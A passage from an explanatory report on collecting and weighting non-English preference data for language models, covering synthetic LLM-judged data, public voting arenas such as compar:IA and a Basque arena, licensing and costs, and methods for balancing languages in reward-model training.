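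Five native speakers then compared 300 pairs of answers for fluency. The trained model beat a version that had learned from machine-translated answers in 67.5% of comparisons. It beat Mistral Nemo, which had served as its judge, in 91.8%. Training with seven other judges gave similar results on an automatic fluency score. The judges themselves scored between 39 and 84 out of 100, while every model trained with them scored between 92 and 94.

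This is because the model's fluency came from pretraining, and the judge only had to recognise a better answer among several that were already in good Norwegian. But replacing the 1,000 English training demonstrations with Norwegian translations lowered the final fluency score from 94.2 to 91.0.

This is a convincing reply for fluency in a language with plenty of text. It's less helpful for languages that no model writes well, because there would be no fluent answers to choose from. It also doesn't extend to values. The judge in the Norwegian experiment had an English reference answer for every prompt, which helps when the question is factual. But if the reference answer was that a young adult should move out, the same method would reward fluent Norwegian answers with the same advice.

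Pretraining data contains some information about local norms, so a model might write an answer that suits Tamil families without being trained on any Tamil comparisons. But a judge model trained on English preferences could still reject that answer.

### Who checked the results?

Most of the reported gains were measured by having one model judge whether another had improved. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that developers should validate LLM judges separately in each language, but few of these experiments did so with native speakers.

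| Work | Languages tested | Who judged the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | 23 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Devine | 6 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| *CAPO* | 11 | GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, plus rule-based checks |
| *CroCo* | 14 | Two LLM judges, plus tests with fixed answers |
| Lin and colleagues | 8 | Reward models trained on the same preference dataset |
| Label propagation | Almost entirely English | Qwen2.5 14B, with four people checking 250 pairs |
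| Aakanksha and colleagues | 6 | GPT-4, with native speakers checking a sample |
| Samuel and colleagues | Norwegian | Five native speakers |

Sometimes the preference data and the final evaluation come from versions of the same model. In Devine's experiment, GPT-4 wrote some of the candidate answers and ranked its own highest on average, and GPT-4 Turbo then graded the finished models. A model that had simply learned to write more like GPT-4 would have scored well.

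Native speakers have confirmed two benefits of synthetic data: more fluent Norwegian and fewer harmful answers in six widely spoken languages. The evidence for general helpfulness is weaker but still fairly good, because different LLM judges found improvements in many languages and *CroCo*'s tests with fixed answers showed little damage. None of these experiments had native speakers judge whether a model's advice on family, religion or manners had become more suitable, and none measured whether synthetic data teaches a model the right level of politeness in Korean or Tamil.

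A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on 10,000 synthetic Tamil comparisons and another on 1,000 comparisons made by Tamil speakers, then asking other Tamil speakers which copy gives better advice. Under the earlier cost assumptions, the 1,000 human comparisons would cost about $23,000.

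## Can communities and public bodies collect their own preference data?

Synthetic data leaves out judgments that only a language's speakers can make, and developers have bought few of these judgments in languages other than English. Governments or language communities could collect them themselves. The best-documented attempt is compar:IA, an arena that the French Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate opened in October 2024. The project began with the question of how to make French data available for training models while respecting copyright.

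### From a visitor's prompt to a published vote

Without creating an account, a visitor to compar:IA ticks a box agreeing that their data can be reused and types a prompt. Two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, react to individual messages, and vote for the model they prefer overall. The site then names the models and estimates how much energy they used. It also suggests prompts, but visitors use these for fewer than 6% of queries.

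A language model checks each conversation for personal data. If it detects any, the team drops the whole conversation along with its votes and reactions, because masking only the sensitive words could miss some or distort the text. This removes about 5% of conversations. It probably affects requests for personal advice most, since someone asking whether to leave their parents' home may well mention a name, an employer or a town. The team publishes the remaining data on the government's open-data site and on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets.

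*compar:IA* reports that the arena had received over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes from more than 300,000 visitors by 7 February 2026. French made up 89% of the prompts and English 9%.

Compar:IA's figure of 250,000 appears to include reactions to single messages. The French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA* lists about 149,000 votes and 93,000 reactions as separate datasets, for a total of about 242,000. A reaction to one message doesn't always show that the user preferred it to the other model's message, so the number of preference comparisons is uncertain. Adding compar:IA to the other public datasets would bring the English share below half if all 250,000 count, but would leave it at 52% if only the votes do.

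The French Ministry of Culture has since merged the data into one French release with about 208,000 preferences and 675,000 pairs of answers, so visitors judged fewer than a third of the pairs they were shown. The release appears to be newer than the February figures, because it covers more than 115 models instead of 104.

### Who turns up

The arena's visitors get no pay, rankings or badges, and the team argues that the votes therefore reflect spontaneous interest. This argument is less convincing for votes cast in schools. Pix, a French public service that teaches and certifies digital skills, has built compar:IA into its courses on AI. Pix (2026) expects to reach 1.5 million pupils this year. Its guide for teachers describes the courses as compulsory for three year groups, the youngest aged about 13. If one pupil in ten voted once, they would add 150,000 votes, about as many as the separate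 votes dataset contained.

School use may already have affected the mix of topics. Science and technology account for 18% of the topic labels and education for 14%, while daily life, home and lifestyle account for less than 3%. A developer looking for French opinions on family obligations would find only a small part of the dataset relevant.

compar:IA collects no demographic information, so nobody can separate the pupils' votes from the adults' or correct for having too many teenagers or people interested in AI. Nor can anyone distinguish a voter in Lyon from one in Dakar. The team is considering optional questions about broad categories of user, which would help even if only some visitors answered.

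The setting also limits the data. People keep confidential work out of prompts that the government may publish, so law, medicine and office tasks are probably underrepresented. Visitors may ask more about French language and culture than they otherwise would, because the site presents itself as a test of both. Some may vote for the longer, faster or more emoji-filled answer without reading both, though paid annotators have some of these habits too.

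### Two weeks in Basque

Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, describe an arena for a much smaller community, Basque speakers. It ran for 14 days and attracted about 1,680 participants, who made 12,890 comparisons. Participants had to report their education and their level of Basque, so users of the data can see how the sample was skewed. Most had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke Basque natively or very well.

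Participants judged which of two answers had better content and which had better Basque, with ties allowed on both. If the two verdicts conflicted, they were also asked which answer was better overall. Many models make obvious mistakes in Basque, so a single vote wouldn't show whether someone rejected an answer for its content or its Basque. Separating the two would be less useful in an English arena.

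The researchers tested ways to adapt Meta's Llama 3.1 to Basque. They trained 17 small versions and one large one on different combinations of Basque text and synthetic instructions, and added two commercial models for comparison. The scores below come from the Bradley-Terry formula, rescaled so that the average score is 1,000.

| Model | Content | Language | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, not adapted | 766 | 783 | 722 |
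| Llama 3.1 8B, adapted with Basque text and instructions in both languages | 1,047 | 1,038 | 1,050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, adapted with Basque text and English instructions | 1,127 | 1,083 | 1,141 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,150 | 1,082 | 1,153 |
| GPT-4o | 1,183 | 1,093 | 1,188 |

The three strongest models score about the same on language, given a margin of error of about 10 to 13 points on each score. GPT-4o's lead over the adapted 70B model comes from content. If the team had seen only the overall scores, it might have spent its next grant on improving the adapted model's Basque, which participants already rated as highly as GPT-4o's.

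The votes also showed which training data mattered. Basque text raised scores by over 300 points when a model had no other Basque training. Adding synthetic instructions to models built on Llama's chat version raised scores by nearly 100 points but barely changed results on automatic tests, so a team relying on those tests could have left the instructions out.

Automatic tests were still useful if they were in Basque. Average results on them correlated with the arena rankings at more than 0.80, and tests that people had originally written in Basque matched the rankings most closely. Spanish tests showed no correlation on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on every Basque test but scored lower in the arena, so even good tests didn't reliably predict how the top models would rank there.

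The organisers gave prizes for activity to attract participants. This increased the number of votes but also brought in people who clicked through comparisons to win. The team had to find and ban them with automatic rules and manual checks. Registration presumably made that easier than on compar:IA, where a repeat visitor gets only a short-lived session identifier.

Sainz and colleagues released the 12,890 comparisons as the first Basque preference dataset but didn't train a model on them, so the experiment doesn't show how much the data would improve a model through DPO or RLHF. It is still good evidence that a community's votes can guide development.

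### Why volunteers more often write text

Cohere's Aya project had a far wider network of nearly 3,000 people in 119 countries, who contributed about 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages to *Aya Dataset*. They wrote new examples, edited existing ones and rated one another's work. The dataset contains mostly demonstrations, not choices between two models' answers to the same prompt. The volunteers' edits could serve as comparisons, but like the corrected translations in *CAPO*, they would mostly record judgments about wording and accuracy.

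Communities have practical reasons to collect written text before comparisons. An answer written by a Yoruba speaker is useful for training even if no existing model can write good Yoruba, while a comparison between two unreadable model answers is of very little use. Text can also be used in translation systems, search engines and spelling checkers, so the value of the volunteers' work doesn't depend on one training method.

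Work on African languages follows this pattern. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on these languages, has produced translations and labelled news text in many of them. Annotators can check this work against a guideline, which they can't do for a preference about how to refuse a relative's request for money. There seems to be no public collection of preference comparisons in an African language nearly as large as the Basque one.

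Pariksha, the evaluation project for ten Indian languages mentioned earlier, is a larger example, but its annotators were paid. It used about 90,000 human judgments from workers at Karya, an Indian organisation that brings digital work to people with low incomes. It shows that annotators outside the usual vendor pools can do this work in large numbers. But it has only 200 prompts, so it is better suited to ranking models than to training them. IndoPref has a similar purpose but is smaller.

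### Who owns a vote, and who may train on it

A preference comparison combines one person's prompt and vote with answers from two companies' models. The French government releases compar:IA's data under Etalab 2.0, its standard open licence, which allows commercial reuse with attribution, but it can't waive the companies' terms. Developers may use answers from proprietary models, and from some open-weight ones, for analysis and evaluation but not for training. The listing by compar:IA (2026) on Mozilla's data-sharing platform carries a similar warning that some model outputs are not reusable.

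This could exclude much of the dataset. In February 2026, 29 of the 104 models were proprietary. If the arena picked two different models at random, the chance that neither was proprietary would be

(75 / 104) × (74 / 103) = 0.52

If the arena picked models evenly, about 48% of comparisons would contain at least one answer that a developer could not train on, even before counting the restricted open-weight models. The real share may differ, since the arena might not pick evenly. A developer could keep the prompts and have unrestricted models answer them, but the old votes would not apply to the new answers.

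The team has little information about who uses the data. On Hugging Face, 778 people had requested access, and 25 of them answered a survey in October 2025. About two thirds of the respondents described themselves as academics or researchers, and a fifth represented private companies. Eight people (32%) used the data mainly to train models. Anyone can download the data from the government's site without registering, so the total number of users is unknown. *compar:IA* describes no commercial chat model trained on the votes. The clearest applications so far are a weekly ranking of models and a study of what French people ask chatbots.

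Some Indigenous communities restrict the use of their language data rather than release it under an open licence. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, holds recordings of spoken Māori under a licence based on guardianship. Outsiders need permission to use the recordings, and benefits from their use should return to the community. A group could apply similar rules to preference comparisons. It would keep some bargaining power with developers, but would have to answer requests, monitor use and possibly pay for a lawsuit. Requiring permission may also deter university teams that an open licence would have helped.

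Ownership is harder to settle when countries share an arena. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open technology for public benefit, lists the French Ministry of Culture as the owner of compar:IA and Apache 2.0 as its software licence, so other governments can run their own copies. According to the compar:IA website, Lithuania, Sweden and Denmark are pilot countries for a common European service, but the participants still have to define how they will govern it together. Until they do, it isn't clear who would decide whether, for example, Lithuanian data should have stricter terms than French data.

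### What an unpaid vote costs

With volunteers, the hourly wage w in the earlier cost formula is zero, but the arena still has to pay for staff, software, publicity and the models' answers. Google, Microsoft and other companies initially gave compar:IA free use of their computing services. The project now pays for these itself and hasn't published a budget.

Suppose compar:IA costs $750,000 a year, enough for a small team and the models. The 16 months to February 2026 would then have cost $1 million, or $4 for each of the 250,000 votes and reactions. Counting only the 149,000 votes, each would have cost $6.71. In the earlier example, the labour for a single paid judgment cost $4.17, so unpaid votes aren't necessarily cheaper. This comparison slightly understates compar:IA's value, because the project also teaches schoolchildren how chatbots differ, which a vendor's annotators don't do.

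The Basque arena was probably cheaper per vote, at least in computing. It ran its own models on 11 graphics processors for two weeks. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per processor, that would cost about $7,400, or 57 cents per comparison. Staff time, prizes and the fees for GPT-4o and Claude would be extra, and staff time could easily be the largest expense.

### Can small languages reach useful numbers?

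The compar:IA team wants tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language. Danish had 1,240 prompts in February 2026, soon after the first versions in other languages appeared, so it needed at least eight times as many. The Danish site is now running. It offers 35 models and has support from Denmark's digitisation agency, according to DataEthics.eu's *Are you all for European Values, Chose a European AI Service*. No Danish vote count seems to be public.

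France has about 68 million people, so compar:IA collected around 3.7 votes and reactions per 1,000 people in 16 months. If Basque has about 800,000 speakers, its arena collected around 16 comparisons per 1,000 speakers in two weeks. The next table applies both rates to other languages to estimate roughly how much data their speakers could provide.

| Language | Judgments at the French rate | Judgments at the Basque rate |
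|---|---|---|
| Danish, 6 million speakers | 22,000 | 97,000 |
| Lithuanian, 3 million speakers | 11,000 | 48,000 |
| A language with 100,000 speakers | 370 | 1,600 |
| A language with 10,000 speakers | 37 | 160 |

Denmark and Lithuania could therefore meet the target without unusual enthusiasm. Even the Basque rate is probably optimistic for the smallest languages, because Basque has universities, public funding and a population that is mostly online and can read and write the language.

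Whether 1,600 comparisons are enough depends on their purpose. As a test set, they would measure an LLM judge's accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 8 points for 160 comparisons and 16 points for 37. A developer could then check whether the judge agrees with the community before using it to label thousands of synthetic pairs. As training data, 1,600 comparisons are few next to the roughly 100,000 that Christian and colleagues needed to largely override pretraining. A small community would do better to write prompts on topics where it expects models to make mistakes, such as forms of address or family duties, than to wait for visitors to raise those topics.

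### Are the volunteers working for companies?

Vendors pay people to compare answers, while arenas ask visitors to do it for free. At ten minutes per judgment and $20 an hour, 250,000 judgments would have cost about $830,000 in wages. If the data is open, the companies best able to use it are often the richest. Nobody asked the visitors whether they wanted to give their work to Google or OpenAI in particular. A language community may object more strongly, since companies that neglected its language for years could then use its data to sell it a better product.

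The figure overstates the work that visitors did. They came with their own questions, got free answers from models they might otherwise have had to pay for, and may have spent only a few seconds on the vote. At one minute each, the wages would be about $83,000. An open licence also makes the data available to universities and small companies that could not buy it. If the data were closed, large developers would still have the private feedback they collect from their own users. Cohere released *Aya Dataset* under a licence that lets its competitors use the volunteers' work too.

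These replies work well for a curious visitor to compar:IA, but less well for a 13-year-old in a compulsory course, who can presumably skip the vote but may not feel free to. Schools could keep the exercise and leave pupils' votes out of the published data unless the pupils and their parents agree. The replies also work less well for Arena, a company that has built a business on visitors' votes and publishes only a small part of them.

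Paying people is the most direct way to get them to contribute judgments, and Karya has also promised workers a share of the proceeds when it resells their data. Prizes for volume worked badly in the Basque arena, but a wage with quality checks wouldn't reward careless clicking in the same way. Wages would also be affordable for small languages. At $20 an hour, 1,600 ten-minute judgments would cost about $5,300, less than the estimated rent for the Basque arena's processors.

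## How should scarce and unequal data be weighted across languages?

Suppose a developer has 90,000 comparisons in English, 9,000 in Hindi and 1,000 in Tamil. By default, training adds up the penalties on all 100,000, so English supplies 90% of the total, Hindi 9% and Tamil 1%. Each language's weight then depends on how many people volunteered and how much data was ordered in the past. In OpenAssistant, Catalan would count for more than Arabic.

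Counting every comparison equally may not give each one equal influence. DPO's scores depend partly on how many tokens a language needs to express the same thing. *CAPO* warns that this can bias training toward languages with shorter token sequences, even if people's preferences are equally strong in every language.

### Who gains under each rule

The developer can choose the weights deliberately by minimising

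w₁ × L₁ + w₂ × L₂ + w₃ × L₃

where each L is the average penalty on one language's comparisons and the weights w add up to 1. The next table uses rough totals of 1.5 billion English speakers, 600 million Hindi speakers and 85 million Tamil speakers. The shares of current users are invented.

| Rule | English | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison equally | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| By speakers | 69% | 27% | 4% |
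| By current users | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Equally by language | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Worst-served language only, if that is Tamil | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Weighting by speakers helps large languages with little data, such as Hindi. Weighting by current users favours English and suits a company that wants to please its existing customers, but it gives little weight to languages whose speakers gave up on the product. Equal weights per language help the smallest languages most, and make each Tamil speaker count about 18 times as much as an English speaker. The worst-served rule puts all the weight on whichever language has the highest penalty, and moves it when another language falls behind. It could direct a lot of effort to a language whose penalty is high only because its annotators disagree.

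In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) examined which languages should take priority under different weightings. They studied technologies such as translation and question answering, and estimated demand in each language as its number of speakers raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 weights languages by their number of speakers, which gives priority to languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. A power of 0 weights all languages equally, which favours small ones such as North Sami and Warlpiri. Values in between favour large, badly served languages, including Amharic, Bengali, Yoruba and Urdu.

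Other language technology, like preference data, doesn't closely follow speaker numbers. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's users predicted the number of research papers on it better than the number of users did. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) reports that Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many language models as Igbo, with about 31 million.

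### Sampling small languages more often

Developers often compromise between giving every comparison equal weight and giving every language equal weight. They draw training examples from each language in proportion to n^a, where n is its number of comparisons and a is between 0 and 1. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), which applies this method to speech recognition for Chinese dialects, explains that training rarely includes the dialects with little data when a is 1. When a is 0, the model may overfit to those dialects, memorising their examples instead of learning general patterns.

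When a is 0.5, each language's weight is the square root of its number of comparisons. The weights are 300 for English, about 95 for Hindi and about 32 for Tamil, so the shares become 70%, 22% and 7%. In a training run of 100,000 draws, each Tamil comparison now appears about seven times instead of once.

| Sampling rule | English / Hindi / Tamil | Uses of each Tamil comparison | Equivalent number of equally weighted comparisons |
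|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 90% / 9% / 1% | 1 | 100,000 |
| a = 0.5 | 70% / 22% / 7% | 7 | 61,000 |
| a = 0.3 | 57% / 28% / 15% | 15 | 29,000 |
| a = 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33 | 8,000 |
| Equal shares, at most 4 uses each | 60% / 36% / 4% | 4 | 50,000 |

The last column is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, a standard formula from survey statistics. It indicates how precisely the weighted data would measure a preference shared by speakers of all three languages. Equal shares would effectively waste over nine tenths of the data for that purpose, because so much of the weight would fall on only 1,000 Tamil comparisons.

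The final row uses the method from *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023), which divides the draws as equally as possible but caps how often any example can repeat. Here, Hindi gains a lot and Tamil gets less than under the square-root rule. Chung and colleagues developed the method for pretraining, where an exponent of 0.3 had been common. In a large run, that exponent would have repeated the smallest languages' text more than 100 times. Their largest model clearly overfitted to Yoruba when they sampled the language this heavily, while a smaller one showed no obvious problem until they trained it for longer. The exponent is still used, for example across 200 languages in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026).

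In tests with German, French and Swahili, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that the best number of times to repeat scarce text rose with the length of training and fell as the supply of that text grew. A developer can also multiply the penalty for errors on Tamil examples instead of drawing them more often. *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) found that translation models learned faster with repeated sampling but risked overfitting, so it proposes sampling small languages heavily at first and less later. *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* (2023) found that training on English first and then on all languages together improved results in Gujarati, Gaelic and Swahili.

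This evidence comes mostly from pretraining and translation, and reward models may tolerate less repetition. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's account of one of its models, reports that reward models memorise their comparisons and collapse on a second pass through them. But *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found no significant loss of accuracy after five passes. A developer should therefore check accuracy on held-out Tamil comparisons before repeating the rest seven times.

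Even without overfitting, giving one language extra weight usually makes a model worse at another. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compared sampling exponents of about 0.7 and 0.3 on a small multilingual model. The lower exponent, which gives small languages more weight, improved predictions of text in the low-resource language but worsened them in several large ones. The developers cared more about the large languages, so they chose not to oversample the small ones.

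### Extra weight can still lose the vote

In the earlier example about leaving the parents' home, an exponent of 0.5 would raise the smaller group's weight from 10% to 25%. If the reward model can't tell the groups apart, the pooled vote would then be exactly tied, and any more weight would put the smaller group's answer ahead for everyone.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a rule to counter RLHF's amplification of small leads. It gives each answer at least some probability in line with the share of people who rank it first. The rule estimates the possible shares from the comparisons, so developers don't need to know who belongs to which group. This helps when groups are hidden, but a Tamil prompt already identifies its language, and a Tamil speaker gains little from a model that gives answers suited to Tamil speakers only some of the time.

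### Do Arena voters disagree by language?

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, looked for disagreement between language groups in the Arena 140k release. They kept 23 models and the four most common prompt languages, which left 26,172 English votes, 4,842 Polish, 3,530 Russian and 2,565 Chinese. For each pair of models, they calculated a reversal rate, which is the chance that two language groups drawn at random prefer opposite models, with larger groups more likely to be drawn. The rate was 42 to 47% in the five most divided pairs. The numbers in brackets below are the total votes on each pair in each language, including votes for the losing model.

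| Models compared | Languages preferring the first | Languages preferring the second | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Opus 4 | Polish (17), Russian (10), Chinese (5) | English (54) | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 | Polish (13), Russian (13), Chinese (8) | English (64) | 45.3% |
| Mistral Medium, Llama 4 Maverick | English (127) | Polish (30), Chinese (19), Russian (14) | 44.3% |
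| o4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | English (115) | Polish (28), Russian (11), Chinese (10) | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, Sonnet 3.7 | Polish (20), Chinese (10) | English (64), Russian (8) | 41.5% |

The published rates match the formula 2s(1 − s), where s is the share of votes from the languages on one side. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, English supplies 54 of 86 votes, or 63%, so the formula gives 2 × 0.63 × 0.37 = 47%. Its maximum is 50%. It doesn't account for how strongly each group prefers its favourite, so a 3 to 2 split among five Chinese votes counts as much as a unanimous one.

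With so few votes, chance could produce several of these reversals. Suppose 60% of voters in every language prefer Opus 4. Gemini 2.0 Flash would still get more votes 32% of the time with five Chinese votes, 17% with ten Russian votes and 20% with 17 Polish votes. All three would happen together about 1% of the time. But 23 models make 253 pairs, and if every pair had similar preferences and vote counts, two or three would show this pattern by chance. Because the table also picks out the most extreme pairs, it is weak evidence that Chinese speakers prefer Gemini 2.0 Flash, or that any other reversal in it is real.

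The broader claim that language groups differ has better support. Khalaf and colleagues used 80% of the votes to choose a mix of models that would suit every language. When tested on the other 20%, the mix also improved results for the worst-served groups, which would be unlikely if the differences between groups were only noise. Those differences may still reflect what people ask about, or how well each model writes Polish, more than differences in values.

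### Protecting the worst-served language

The mix, called a robust lottery, gives the probability of using each model. An ordinary maximal lottery sets these probabilities so that no rival model would win more than half of the pooled votes on average. On the Arena data, it always chooses Gemini 2.5 Pro. A robust lottery allows for the balance of languages to shift by up to a chosen amount, and uses the probabilities that do best under the least favourable balance. If the balance can shift completely, these are the probabilities that do best for whichever language would fare worst.

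A hypothetical case with two models shows the tradeoff. English speakers prefer X to Y by 60 to 40, and Polish speakers prefer Y to X by the same margin. If English has more votes, the ordinary lottery always uses X. X gets at least half of the English votes against either model, but only 40% of the Polish votes against Y. Using each model half the time guarantees at least 45% of the votes in each language, which raises the minimum for Polish speakers by five points and lowers it for English speakers by the same amount.

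On the Arena votes, the robust lottery spread probability across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. Khalaf and colleagues describe the loss for the best-served groups as modest. They also give a formula for how far sampling error might shift the balance of languages, which comes to about 2.4% of the total weight for 37,109 votes in four languages at 95% confidence. Sampling error can't justify allowing a larger shift, so that decision would have to be based on fairness or future users.

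A service that detects the prompt's language could avoid the compromise by using X for English and Y for Polish. The robust lottery is more useful when the service can't identify a user's group or has to pick one set of models for everybody. But it protects only the groups in the calculation, so it gives no weight to Tamil speakers, who may be worse served than any of the four.

### Giving weight to distinctive choices

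Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, weight individual comparisons instead of whole languages. They start with a general reward model and adapt it to one country at a time, using PRISM data from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Their method, SCPO, first removes most comparisons that the general model already predicts correctly. When the general model prefers the answer that the annotator rejected, SCPO then gives the comparison a weight of

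exp(−gap / β)

where the gap is the difference between the general model's two scores and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β at 1, a gap of one point gives a weight of 0.37, and a gap of three points gives 0.05. Small disagreements therefore count most. Oh and colleagues reason that very large ones are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views, and some of their examples do involve garbled answers.

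| Accuracy with the OpenAssistant reward model | Mexico | Average of seven countries |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 51.6% | 58.6% |
| Ordinary training on the country's data | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| SCPO, standard settings | 67.7% | 62.7% |
| SCPO, tuned settings | 63.4% | 63.4% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 7 points is for Mexico, compared with ordinary training at the standard settings. The average gain was only 0.6 points, or 1.3 after tuning. With Tülu 3, a newer and larger reward model, the best version gained less than 0.2 points on average. Mexico's result is also uncertain because the published percentages imply a test set of just 122 comparisons, so a 7-point gain amounts to about eight comparisons. The paper's error bars of under two points come from repeated training runs and don't include the uncertainty from the small test set.

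SCPO also gives little weight to a community's strongest disagreements with the general model. On comparisons where a country's annotators disagreed with that model, the tuned version predicted only 29% of their choices. Training on all these disagreements at full weight raised that share to 63% but cut overall accuracy to 47%. If most Tamil annotators firmly rejected advice that the general model scored highly, SCPO would treat their choices much like errors.

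The experiment groups people by country, and its data is in English. Oh and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to Spanish in Mexico or Hebrew in Israel. SCPO is a promising way to use a small dataset efficiently, but it hasn't yet been tested on languages with unequal amounts of data.

### One reward model or several?

A developer could avoid some of these trade-offs by training a separate reward model for each language. Wang and colleagues compared models trained on the English parts of Nvidia's dataset, on its multilingual part, and on the whole dataset.

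| Training data | Ordinary model: RM-Bench | Ordinary model: JudgeBench | Critique-writing model: RM-Bench | Critique-writing model: JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts | 79.9% | 73.7% | 82.8% | 73.4% |
| Multilingual part | 82.4% | 69.4% | 84.2% | 72.3% |
| Everything | 78.5% | 68.9% | 82.7% | 75.1% |

Ordinary reward models did worse on both tests when trained on the pooled data than when trained on either dataset alone. The English-trained model was much more biased toward long answers, which suggests that the models learned different habits from the two kinds of data. Models that write a critique before giving a score handled the mixture better, but each judgment takes over 100 times as much computing. Both tests are in English, and pooling may have hurt results more because the two vendors annotate differently than because the languages differ.

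A shared model can do well on multilingual tests. Anugraha and colleagues found that their largest multilingual judge averaged 85.0%, about four points more than Nvidia's much larger one. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that preferences learned in English gave more accurate rewards across five languages than a reward model trained on multilingual Arena votes. But the study used GPT-4o to judge which rewards were accurate, so the result isn't good evidence about what speakers of those languages want.

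Separate reward models work badly for small groups. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) examined a method that trains one reward model per group, then optimises for the worst-off group. In a test with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. Their alternative learns shared features from everyone's comparisons and a small set of weights for each group. It won up to 20% more often than the separate models. None of the groups in these experiments were language communities, but the same design could use Tamil comparisons to adjust a model that had learned about accuracy and clarity from English.

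A rough calculation shows when a language's own data becomes more useful than the pooled data. For a single question, let p be the share of its speakers who prefer answer A, and d the difference between p and the pooled share. If the pooled share is known precisely, the language's own comparisons give a better estimate on average once their number exceeds

p(1 − p) / d²

When p is 20% and the pooled share is 56%, two comparisons are enough. When p is 50% and the pooled share is 55%, more than 100 are needed. A real dataset covers thousands of questions, so it needs far more comparisons in total unless the model can generalise from one question to another.

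A shared reward model is therefore the better choice for correctness, reasoning and clear safety cases, and for languages with only a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons. Separate models make sense for languages with plenty of data on subjects where their speakers clearly disagree with speakers of other languages. For Tamil, with 1,000 comparisons and probably some distinctive views on family life, a shared model with a small Tamil-specific part looks like the best option. The developer would need to hold back some of the 1,000 comparisons for testing, and 300 would be enough to measure the model's accuracy to within about five or six percentage points.
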